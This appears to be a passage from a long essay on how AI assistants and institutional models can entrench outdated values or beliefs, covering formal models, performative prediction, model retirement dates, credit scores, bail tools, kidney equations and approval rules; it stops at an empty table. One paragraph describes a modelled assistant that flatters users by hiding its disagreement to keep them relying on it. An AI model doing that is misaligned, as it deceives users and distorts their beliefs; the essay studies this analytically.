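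λ describes the whole assistant and not just its weights. A chatbot with frozen weights that keeps notes on its user has a λ above zero, because the notes change as the user does. The frozen row therefore fits an assistant with no memory, or one whose notes nobody updates.

Learning about the user may not be enough to prevent entrenchment if part of the assistant stays fixed. In an extension, Tomašev and colleagues add values written by the developer, which pull M towards them. They solve it for a society that does not change. If society keeps changing and the developer never revises the written values, the gap between the user and society again grows without limit. For instance, with λ at 0.1 and an equally strong pull from the developer's values, the user moves at half of society's speed.

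In another extension, E partly follows what people currently value, as a legislature follows its voters, at a rate the paper calls institutional responsiveness. People who change slowly then slow the institution down, which leaves them less to catch up with. If responsiveness is 0.05, the same as w, society without AI moves at half the speed that outside forces such as new technology would otherwise produce. An assistant with λ = 0.1 reduces this to a third of the speed those forces would produce, and one with λ = 0.01 to a twelfth.

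All of this assumes that E is the right place to be. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant would help people by holding them back from such a shift.

### What happens when people stop using the assistant

A user whose assistant keeps offering the attitudes of ten years ago will probably stop listening to it. The model includes a measure of use, which falls as the distance between V and M grows, but this measure only affects how much of the user's business the assistant handles, and so how well the two do overall. It doesn't reduce α, so in the model the assistant still pulls just as strongly on a user who has almost stopped using it.

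Tomašev and colleagues write down a general version in which use would affect the pull, then set it aside to concentrate on other things. Putting it back is a fairly simple calculation, and it changes the result for frozen assistants far more than for slow ones. Suppose that society moves 0.002 units a step and use falls off at the paper's default rate:

- The slow learner (λ = 0.01) stays only 0.2 units behind its user, so the user still relies on it 82% of the time. Multiplying the pull by 82% reduces the user's lag from 220 steps to 184.
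- The frozen assistant gets further and further from its user. If the pull weakens as use declines, the user's lag rises to about 210 steps after nearly 400 steps, then falls back towards the 20 steps of a person with no assistant.

The unlimited gap in the table therefore depends on people still following an assistant they no longer agree with. When they can leave, the slow-learning assistant does more lasting harm, because it stays close enough to its users that they don't notice how far both have fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

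In another variant, the assistant flatters the user by hiding part of its disagreement, which makes the user more likely to keep relying on it. With the constant pull assumed originally, a user of the frozen assistant would rely on it only 11% of the time after 1,000 steps. If flattery cut the effect of the disagreement by 90%, the user would rely on it about 80% of the time.

A constant α may be unrealistic for a chatbot that people choose, but it's a reasonable first guess for a tool they have to use. Caseworkers use the eligibility assistant because their manager requires it, and applicants can't take their claims to another benefits office. Staff could still ignore the assistant's drafts, so its pull would depend on how easy the office made it to override them.

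### How shared beliefs can become locked in

Qiu and colleagues model a different problem, in which a group of people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown, unchanging quantity. In the benefits office, this might be the share of applicants with a missing birth certificate who are committing fraud. The people and the AI each take a noisy measurement at every step and become more confident as measurements accumulate.

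The people don't talk to one another, but they all tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines the report with their own measurements. The model has three main symbols:

- N is the number of participants, including the AI, so there are N − 1 people.
- λ1 is the weight that the AI gives each person's belief. A weight of 1 accepts that person's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 counts a tenth of it.
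- λ2 is the weight that each person gives the AI's belief.

These are weights of trust, so neither is the same thing as the learning rate λ in the other model.

A model that learns from its users and the users themselves reinforce each other's beliefs when nobody keeps track of where those beliefs came from. For example, a caseworker tells the AI that she is suspicious of a certain kind of applicant. The AI includes her suspicion in its summary, and she takes the summary as independent support for it. She then reports back with more confidence, and the AI counts her original evidence again.

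Whether confidence in old evidence keeps growing depends on the product (N − 1)λ1λ2. When all the people report the same confidence, the AI adds up N − 1 reports, each multiplied by λ1, and its summary reaches each person multiplied by λ2. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies the old evidence by this product. If the product is below 1, the effect of the repetition dies away, new measurements come to outweigh it, and everyone's belief converges on the truth. If the product is above 1, confidence in the old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so new measurements eventually stop making any difference.

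With N = 101, the product is 100 × λ1 × λ2. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 1. If both are 0.11, it is 1.21, and after 50 passes through the loop the group's first measurements count nearly 14,000 times as much as they did originally. In simulations run 15 times at each of three values of the product, the group's belief approached the truth at 0.9, approached it but with too much confidence at 1.0, and settled on a wrong value in every run at 1.1.

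If the AI learns nothing from users, λ1 is 0, so the product is also 0, regardless of how many people there are or how much they trust the AI. Qiu and colleagues state their result about chatbots only for λ1 above 0, but their more general theorem covers this case and implies that everyone reaches the truth. However, an AI with λ1 = 0 still takes its own measurements, so it isn't quite frozen.

The case of a fully frozen AI, which also takes no new measurements, goes one step beyond the paper. Suppose the AI is wrong but as confident as if it had taken 1,000 measurements, and people give it a weight of 0.5. Its wrong estimate counts as much as 500 of a person's own measurements. It makes up half of that person's belief after 500 steps and a tenth after 4,500, and its share keeps shrinking. The frozen AI therefore delays people from reaching the truth for a long time but doesn't prevent them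 from reaching it.

The theorem is weaker than its wording suggests because "false" means any value other than the exact truth. A group that had gathered plenty of evidence before becoming overconfident might settle very close to the right answer and do little harm. Group size also matters a great deal, but a large N doesn't guarantee lock-in because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave 100 people together the weight of one person, λ1 would be 0.01, the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

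### Simulated arguments and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the equations with language models. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Another copy of the model played an expert authority, which in fact took its views from the group. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and updated their opinions.

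On all four topics the opinions converged, usually near one end of the 0-to-1 scale. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two groups, with an average near the middle, but after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

Much of this could come from the instructions. The researchers told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. They gave nobody new evidence. The same small model also simulated everyone, so a tendency built into it could have moved them all in one direction. More importantly for frozen models, the experiment had no authority whose opinion never changed. Such an authority might well have made the group converge too, by repeating the same opinion to everybody for 200 rounds.

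Their evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, held through a third-party website over about a year. The researchers extracted more than five million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on neighbouring branches. They then scored how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread across the tree, from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated). The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

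Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When they included every concept, diversity fell for both models. But this larger set contained many near-identical messages, probably from software using the site for free access to ChatGPT. Without those messages, GPT-3.5-turbo again showed a rise in diversity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering more uses for chatbots. Specialised work may also have moved from one model to the other, though they don't think this explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

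They also looked at the three dates when the website switched to a new model version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the diversity trend on one of those dates would point to the new version. The main measure showed a statistically significant downward bend at all three dates. Another measure, the spread of topics, bent upwards at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, but that result narrowly missed significance.

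Finally, they followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for language, time and habits of use. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell.

The WildChat results are weak evidence that learning from users causes entrenchment. They concern what people wrote about, and people can ask about fewer subjects without changing their minds on any of them. Each version was also frozen while people used it, so a switch replaced one frozen model with another that differed in many ways besides whatever it had learned from users. To isolate the effect of learning from users, a developer would have to give similar users two versions that differed only in whether their training included recent conversations.

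### Why the two models disagree

Tomašev and colleagues measure how far people are from a target that keeps moving, so old information gets steadily less useful and an AI that holds on to it does harm. Qiu and colleagues ask whether people converge on a fixed truth. There, old information stays as useful as new information, and the harm comes from counting it more than once.

The people in the two models also learn differently. In the first, they always move a fixed fraction w towards current conditions and never become sure of anything, so a frozen assistant can pull them back indefinitely. In the second, they average all their measurements and grow more confident with each one, so they eventually outweigh a frozen AI. But if the truth moved steadily, that average would lie about halfway between where the truth started and where it is now, and its distance from the truth would grow without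 limit even if nobody used AI. This is another inference from the equations, and it means that the second model's favourable result about frozen AI doesn't carry over to questions whose answers change.

The first model leaves out the danger in the second. In the first model, each assistant learns only from its own user, and neither of them keeps a count of evidence that could grow out of control. When society doesn't change, the pair always reaches E. The two papers are therefore compatible, and an institution could have both problems. Whether families think of care as work changes over time. But the share of applicants with a missing birth certificate who are committing fraud may hardly change for years, and there the office should worry more about an assistant and its caseworkers confirming each other's suspicions.

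A third model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), helps to connect them. Each person starts with one piece of evidence about a fixed truth, then adjusts their beliefs toward those of the people around them. Each belongs to a majority or a minority and mostly listens to their own group, so without AI the population as a whole tends to give the majority's evidence too much weight. An AI then collects everyone's beliefs, combines them and feeds the result back.

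A developer can't know exactly how separate the two groups are or how much each relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether the developer could weight the groups so that the AI improved the final belief in all the circumstances they considered. They prove that a range of weights works if the AI updates slowly enough, but essentially none does if it updates too quickly, because the AI keeps taking in beliefs that it has already influenced. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast AI that helps in a particular society whose details the developer knows.

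Their proofs do not quite cover a frozen AI, but the formula implies that an AI that collected everyone's beliefs once, at the start, and never updated would eventually bring the whole population to the combined belief it formed then. If it had weighted everyone equally, this would be the best estimate possible, because it would combine all the evidence before people had begun to repeat one another. A training cutoff can therefore keep the data independent, though it also makes them old. If the first collection left out the minority, however, everyone would end up with the majority's view permanently.

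The table summarises how the three models treat different kinds of AI. The entries for frozen AI are derivations from the papers' equations.

| | Tomašev and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues | Acemoglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people are trying to follow | Values that keep changing | A fixed truth, with new evidence at every step | A fixed truth, with evidence only at the start |
| Frozen AI | The gap grows without limit if people keep following the AI | People reach the truth, perhaps after a long delay | Everyone adopts the AI's first collection of beliefs |
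| AI that learns slowly or gives users little weight | A long but limited lag | People reach the truth if the product stays at or below 1 | The developer can choose weights that help in all the cases considered |
| AI that learns quickly or gives users much weight | A short lag | False beliefs lock in once the product exceeds 1 | Essentially no weights help in all those cases |

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones, each learning about one topic from the people who know most about it. The local ones improve beliefs on every topic, and replacing them with the global one worsens beliefs on at least one. For a national agency, this would favour letting each office's model learn from its own specialists, although the offices would then treat similar applicants differently.

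### When retraining corrects an error

In these models, AI changes what people believe. An institution's model can also change the facts it later learns from, because officials act on its output. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay. If the applicant then defaults, the bank's records appear to confirm the prediction, even though the prediction helped cause the default.

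Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. The usual response is to keep retraining the model on the latest data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use would return the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data, and if the measure of error that training minimises meets certain mathematical conditions. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model.

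Stability matters for lock-in because a stable model stays the same even as the institution keeps retraining it. The bank's staff would see predictions that matched the results and have no obvious reason to look further. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model doesn't necessarily make the fewest errors once its own influence is taken into account, though under their conditions it is close to the model that does.

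Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple rule for what retraining does to an error. He divides the outcome that a model predicts into a part that would be there whatever the model said, which he calls the stable signal, and a part that the model's own prediction causes. In the simplest case,

next prediction = stable signal + b × current prediction

where b is the strength of the feedback. The distance between the prediction and its final resting point is multiplied by b at each retraining. It shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows if b is outside that range.

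An invented case shows why shrinking isn't always an improvement. Suppose inspectors would find fraud in 4% of a certain type of claim if they had no prediction to go on. When the model predicts more fraud, they look harder and record more doubtful cases as fraud, so each percentage point of predicted fraud adds half a point to the fraud rate in next year's records (b is 0.5). Each year the office retrains the model on the previous year's records.

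| Model | First prediction | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, starts too high | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9.5% | 8% |
| Retrained, starts correct | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7.5% | 8% |
| Frozen, starts too high | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Frozen, starts correct | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Retraining brings both offices to a prediction of 8%, which is twice the true figure but matches their records exactly. This helps the office that began with a bad estimate and harms the one that began with a good one. If b were 1.2, even an office that started at the correct 4% would go on to predict 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and its predictions would keep rising until the inspectors had no more cases to find.

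Hardt offers two ways to deal with this. The developer can penalise large predictions during training, which weakens the feedback and can make retraining settle even when b is above 1. The office can also measure the feedback by comparing successive versions of the model. In the first row, the prediction fell by 6 points and then by 3, so b is 3/6, or 0.5. Subtracting half of 20 from 14 leaves the true figure, 4%. A model that never changes would not give the office a series of predictions to compare. The method also requires conditions to stay the same across versions, so a new law or a change of inspectors partway through would spoil the calculation.

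His result also requires every type of case to keep appearing in the data, though the model may make some types rarer. Lenders often break this condition. If a bank's model rejects everyone without a credit history, the bank never finds out which of them would have repaid. The bank can retrain the model every night on the loans it did make, but it will learn nothing about the applicants it rejected, so for them the model might as well be frozen.

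Similar limits apply to models that generate text. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a proof that retraining converges if earlier versions of the model produced a small enough share of the new training data. A tribunal could easily exceed such a limit if its models write most of its rulings and its next model trains on those rulings.

### Police patrols and the records they produce

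Predictive policing, in which software uses past records to predict where crime will occur, is a standard example of this kind of feedback. Officers record many offences because they were there to see them. If the software sends them back to the places with the most records, its predictions will partly reflect where the police have already been.

Whether retraining makes this worse depends on how the department uses the predictions. Two hypothetical districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. By chance, North accounts for 60 of the first 100 offences on record. Each year patrols find another 100 offences, split between the districts in the same proportion as the patrols.

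If the department divides its patrols according to the recorded shares, North gets 60% of them and produces about 60% of the new records. On average the error neither grows nor shrinks, and retraining every year is no better than freezing the model at the start. If the department instead sends every patrol to the district with the most records, North's share of the records rises from 60% to 80% after one year (160 of 200) and 87% after two (260 of 300), and South's crimes stop being recorded. This second policy breaks Hardt's condition that every type of case must keep appearing.

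Suppose that residents also report 100 offences a year, half in each district, and that the department retrains its model only on the latest year's records. In the first year North has 60 offences found by patrols and 50 reported by residents, or 55% of the total. Its share falls to 52.5% the next year and keeps falling towards 50%. The error halves each year because the residents' reports, which stay evenly split, make up half the data. In practice the reports would have errors too, because people report some crimes more readily than others, and residents who distrust the police may not call them at all.

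Patrols can also prevent crime, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, so predicting more crime in a district can lead to less crime there. If each extra point in North's predicted share lowers its share of next year's crime by half a point, retraining moves the prediction from 60% to 45%, then 52.5%, then 48.75%. Each prediction overshoots but is closer to the truth than the last. If each extra point lowered North's share by more than one point, the swings would get larger.

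The benefits office doesn't receive independent reports from neighbours, but it could get similar evidence by checking a random sample of claims each year, whatever the model predicted. The inspectors would have to work without seeing the prediction, or the same feedback would affect the sample. If the true rate of fraud were 4%, an audit of 500 claims would find about 20 cases, give or take eight or nine, which would be enough to show that a stable and apparently accurate prediction of 8% was wrong.

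## How long institutions keep a fixed model in service

The harm from an uncorrected error depends heavily on the model's service life, which is the time between an institution's first and last use of a model version. Companies that sell access to language models usually withdraw each version within about two and a half years, but lenders and hospitals have relied on some fixed formulas for more than twenty years.

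### Retirement dates for language models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 tests into one index of what language models can do. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so its count somewhat overstates how often the best model changed.

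A model can stay in use for a long time after others surpass it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that subscribers would lose it on 14 October, less than six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page revised around 10 October, describes GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 but not GPT-5.5, which fits the announcement but doesn't confirm that the model was removed that day. Developers can still use GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model. In November 2026 OpenAI listed no date for shutting it down there.

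The API dates matter more to institutions, because a benefits office's eligibility assistant would normally access its model through the API. The table gives the time from release to the end of API access for several models. The dates are those published by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of autumn 2026.

| Model | Released | API access ends | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
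| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

All of these periods are shorter than the three years after which Volokh would replace an AI judge, and vendors guarantee customers little time beyond them. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and says it won't retire most of its current models until at least about a year after their release. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, has offered each version for at least 12 months, plus six more for customers already using it. *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that "long-term support" for GPT-5.3-Codex in the business versions of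 Copilot, a programming assistant, ends on 4 February 2027, one day less than a year after the model's release.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised versions and perhaps two weeks for previews. Yet on 14 October 2026 it told users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that the models would shut down on 14 January, three months later. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either applied. An office that had trained its own version of one of these models would lose that version too, because a customised version shuts down with the model it is based on.

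Anthropic says developers retire models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces users to switch models and ends researchers' access to the old versions. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some subscribers said they needed more time and preferred it to its successor, then removed it again on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

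A benefits office that rents its model therefore can't keep it for twenty years. It has to choose and test a replacement, and someone might notice the outdated savings limit while doing so, unless the office copies its old instructions to the new model.

An institution could avoid forced retirement of a model by running it on the institution's own computers. Several strong models in Epoch AI's list, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, have open weights, which anyone can download and keep running. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. These options suit institutions that want stability, so the quick turnover of rented models is weak evidence of how long a court or hospital would keep a model it controls itself.

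### The credit score behind American mortgages

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, and their rules largely determine how American lenders assess borrowers. In 1995 both companies began encouraging lenders to use FICO scores, which the firm Fair Isaac calculates from credit records to estimate how likely people are to fall behind on their debts. The versions that became standard for mortgages are now known as Classic FICO. Inman's *Why Fannie Mae And Freddie Mac Still Won't Accept VantageScore 4.0* (2025) reports that these versions had been in use for nearly three decades.

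In 2014, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that credit scores overstated the risk of lending to people with medical debts. Fair Isaac released a new model, FICO Score 9, which ignored debts in collection once the borrower had paid them, but mortgage lenders kept using Classic FICO, which still counted them. Classic FICO also uses only what people owe at the time of scoring, while later models account for whether their balances have been rising or falling.

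In 2018 Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act, which required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to set up a process for approving other credit scores for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies it regulates (Orrick, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models*, 2026). In October 2022 the agency approved FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the three big credit bureaus. Lenders still couldn't use either score for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In July 2025 the agency's director, Bill Pulte, ordered the two companies to accept VantageScore 4.0, but four months later Inman reported that they weren't ready.

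The delay came mostly from everything lenders had tied to the old score. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees that depend partly on the borrower's score. A 700 on a new model may not carry the same risk as a 700 on the old one, so the companies had to work out new fees. Inman reported that lenders were waiting for these fees and didn't expect them before late 2026. Lenders also lacked the historical scores they needed to compare FICO Score 10T with borrowers' actual behavior. In December 2025, the two companies agreed with Fair Isaac to publish such scores, according to a Fannie Mae guide. They planned to cover loans acquired between April 2013 and September 2025, and they released the data on 1 July 2026, as Nunes (2026) reported in *GSEs Release Historical FICO 10T Data, Expand VantageScore 4.0 file*.

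FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced on 22 April that the companies were adopting their first new mortgage scores in decades. The first rollout of VantageScore 4.0 covered only 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. The companies opened it to all approved lenders on 9 September, according to FHFA. Lenders may still choose Classic FICO. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* notes that FICO Score 10T isn't yet available for loans delivered to Fannie Mae.

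The eight years between the Act and general access to a second score are better evidence of lock-in than Classic FICO's three decades of use. For much of the time before the Act, lenders may have been content with a score that ranked borrowers fairly well. But after Congress asked for competition in 2018, the old score was still the only choice. Pressure over price helped to change this. FHFA presented the change as a way to lower costs after years of rising prices, and never claimed that Classic FICO had stopped working.

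In July 2022 the three credit bureaus removed paid medical debts from people's credit reports. This reduced one of Classic FICO's faults without any change to its formula, because the score could no longer count those debts.

### Bail tools and "zombie predictions"

Pretrial risk tools estimate how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss court or be arrested for a new crime. A foundation set up by Laura and John Arnold developed the best-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment, from roughly 750,000 past cases. Kentucky began using it statewide in 2013. Many places adopted such tools as part of reforms meant to keep fewer people in jail.

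In the 2018 law review article *Danger Ahead*, Koepke and Robinson pointed out that bail reforms could make pretrial risk assessment tools inaccurate. The tools are trained on data from defendants who went through the old system. If a county starts sending text reminders or offering lifts to court, fewer people will miss their hearings, but the tool will keep estimating the old risk. Koepke and Robinson call these outdated estimates "zombie predictions".

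Court reminders show how large the error could be. In a New York City experiment, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text messages reduced missed appearances by 21%. If 20% of a group of defendants missed court before reminders, the same reduction would lower that to about 16%. The estimate from a tool trained before the reminders would still be 20%, and a judge who detains anyone at 18% or above would keep detaining people whose risk is now below that limit.

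The Intercept (2020) describes a similar case from Kentucky, where a risk assessment rated people without a permanent address as high risk. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the state's branch of the Bail Project, an organisation that helps defendants, said that her homeless clients did return to court when it assisted them. Her experience isn't a controlled comparison, but it illustrates how a prediction that may have been accurate for homeless defendants in general can fail once they get help.

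New conditions can also make an old tool too optimistic. In January 2017, New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail and introduced the Public Safety Assessment. The state's courts later reported that defendants' appearance rate had fallen slightly, from 92.7% in 2014 to 89.4% in 2017. A reform that releases more people may release some who are less likely to return to court, which could cancel the benefit of court-date reminders. A county could learn which way its tool was wrong only by checking the predictions against local outcomes.

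Some results are hard to interpret even after such a check. The Appeal quoted figures from Cook County, Illinois, showing that police rearrested 1% of people with a violence flag for a new violent offence, compared with 0.5% of people without one. A judge could easily assume the flag meant a much higher risk. But violent rearrests are rare under any system, and judges may have detained the most dangerous of the flagged people, so these figures can't show that old data were to blame.

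Detention also delays correction of the tool's errors. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so the county never learns whether the tool was right about that person, just as the bank never learns whether it was right to reject an applicant. A small county may need years to collect enough outcomes from the people it releases to check the tool.

Many jurisdictions still use pretrial risk assessment tools. Opposition has come mainly from people worried about racial disparities. The Pretrial Justice Institute, once a leading supporter, withdrew its backing in February 2020. That November, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment statewide. Neither decision was based on whether the training data were out of date, and a county that responded to the concerns about race could still have kept a tool trained on outdated data.

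### The race term in kidney equations

Laboratories estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues published an equation for this estimate, based on 1,628 patients in an American study. Black patients in the study had better measured kidney function on average than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level, so the equation multiplied their estimates by a fixed number. That number was about 1.21 in the simplified version that many laboratories adopted, and 1.159 in a successor published in 2009.

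In 2008, before that successor appeared, van Deventer and colleagues found that the earlier equation worked better for Black patients in South Africa without its race term. Critics also objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass or any other biological difference supposed to explain the original result. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, dropped the term in 2017, but most laboratories kept it.

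The race term in the 2009 equation could delay when a Black patient joined the queue for a kidney transplant. In the United States, adults can start to accumulate waiting time before dialysis once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below (in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size). A white patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but for a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine, the laboratory would multiply 18 by 1.159 and report 20.9, so the patient would have to wait until the illness got worse. The adjustment delayed eligibility in this way for Black patients whose unadjusted estimate was between about 17.3 and 20.

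A hospital could delete the multiplication in a few minutes, but deleting it alone didn't make the equation accurate. Inker and colleagues (2021) compared estimates with direct measurements of kidney function and found these typical errors for Black patients:

- With the race term, the 2009 equation put their kidney function 3.7 units too high.
- With the term simply removed, it put their kidney function 7.1 units too low.
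- A new equation, fitted without race from the start, put it 3.6 units too low, and put other patients' kidney function 3.9 units too high.

An estimate that is too low can also harm a patient, for instance by leading a doctor to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. The choice therefore meant deciding which errors to accept and who should bear them, which better data couldn't settle. The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force in 2020 after medical students and doctors campaigned against the term. In September 2021 the task force recommended the new equation, which needs only creatinine, age and sex, all of which laboratories already had.

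After that, at least one institution moved fast. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list from July 2022, about ten months after the recommendation. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black patients who had lost waiting time and restore it. By spring 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,000 people had received credit for earlier waiting, averaging about two years. Replacing the equation alone wouldn't have given them this credit, because someone had to review the equation's past results.

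### Why the old formulas lasted

| Formula | In use from | Early published evidence or warning of a defect | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO for mortgages | 1995 | 2014 | A second score open to all approved lenders in September 2026, with Classic FICO still allowed |
| Public Safety Assessment | 2013 | 2018 | No general replacement |
| Race term in kidney equations | 1999 | 2008 | New equation in 2021, required for the transplant list in 2022 |

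These delays arose because other people had based mortgage fees, judges' guidelines and a transplant threshold on the formulas' output, not because the formulas were hard to change. The Social Security Administration's old dictionary of occupations survived for the same reason. Where one body had authority over everyone who used the output, as the transplant network did, change came quickly once experts had agreed on an alternative. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had similar power over lenders but also had to protect a market that priced loans by the old score.

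These cases can't show how long a typical formula lasts, because people study the formulas that cause trouble for decades and forget the ones an office dropped after a year. They also involve short formulas that anyone can inspect, while a language model is far harder to check for an outdated assumption. But a language model may be easier to remove, because an office is less likely to build a fee schedule around the model's drafts than around a three-digit score.

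### Approval rules that favour an unchanged model

Regulation sometimes makes changing a model more expensive than leaving it alone. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits, who gets credit and how courts apply the law. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) has to assess whether it meets these requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

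A new savings limit in the benefits assistant's instructions probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, since the assistant would be doing the same job under current law. Replacing the underlying model might count. If the office made a substantial modification itself, it would take on the provider's legal duties, so it has a strong reason to leave such changes to the supplier. The provider of a benefits or credit system can usually carry out the assessment without an outside body, which reduces the burden.

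A transitional rule in the EU AI Act may matter more. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the Act's duties for them start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The National Law Review reported that, under an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A lender that bought a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as the design didn't change significantly. The Act as passed in 2024 requires public authorities' older systems to comply by 2 August 2030, but it sets no such date for private lenders.

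American medical-device law similarly requires a manufacturer to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a device cleared for sale if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This would be slow for a model that might improve every few months. Congress partly addressed the problem in December 2022 by letting the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

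For example, the maker of a program that finds tumours in scans could seek approval for a plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan might require each new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans, with no more false alarms than the old version. If a version passed, the company could release it without another submission. The EU's AI Act also exempts changes to a continually learning system from a new assessment if the provider set them out in the first one.

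Plans of this kind work well for changes that people can foresee. A manufacturer in 2009 could have planned to refit a kidney equation as it collected data from new patients, but it probably wouldn't have planned to remove race from the equation. A list written in advance is likely to omit changes that follow from shifts in what society considers fair.

Regulators have good safety reasons for these rules besides the fact that tests cover only one version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update can make a model more accurate and still make the people working with it perform worse. Doctors learn when to trust a program and when to check it. If a new version makes mistakes in cases where the old one was reliable, they may accept its wrong answers out of habit. An adaptive model could introduce such mistakes repeatedly, and doctors would have no release date as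 a warning. A patient or applicant who challenges a decision also needs to know which version made it.

The rules are weaker on the risks of leaving a model unchanged. Both the EU and the FDA expect companies to watch for problems after a product goes on sale, and regulators can order corrections. But a company that changes its model has to show that the new version is safe, while one that keeps the old version usually has to act only after somebody finds a fault. The kidney equation's fault took years to attract enough attention. A regulator could reduce this imbalance by making approvals expire after, say, three years, so that companies also needed new evidence to keep a model. Companies would then have to pay to retest some models that still worked.

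### Calculating the age of a model's information

Retirement schedules and slow approvals both affect how old a model's information is when someone relies on it. Suppose a model has a training cutoff of January 2027. The developer spends nine months on further training and tests, and releases it in October 2027. A benefits office then needs another twelve months to choose the model, audit it and connect it to the office's files, so caseworkers first use it in October 2028, when its newest information is already 21 months old.

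The information gets one month older with every month of use. If the office keeps the model for L months, its average age over that period is

average age = gap from cutoff to release + procurement time + L/2

because the average day of use falls halfway through the model's service life. With a three-year life this gives 9 + 12 + 18 = 39 months. With a twenty-year life it gives 9 + 12 + 120 = 141 months, or nearly twelve years.

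| Arrangement | Cutoff to release | Procurement | Service life | Average age | Age on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
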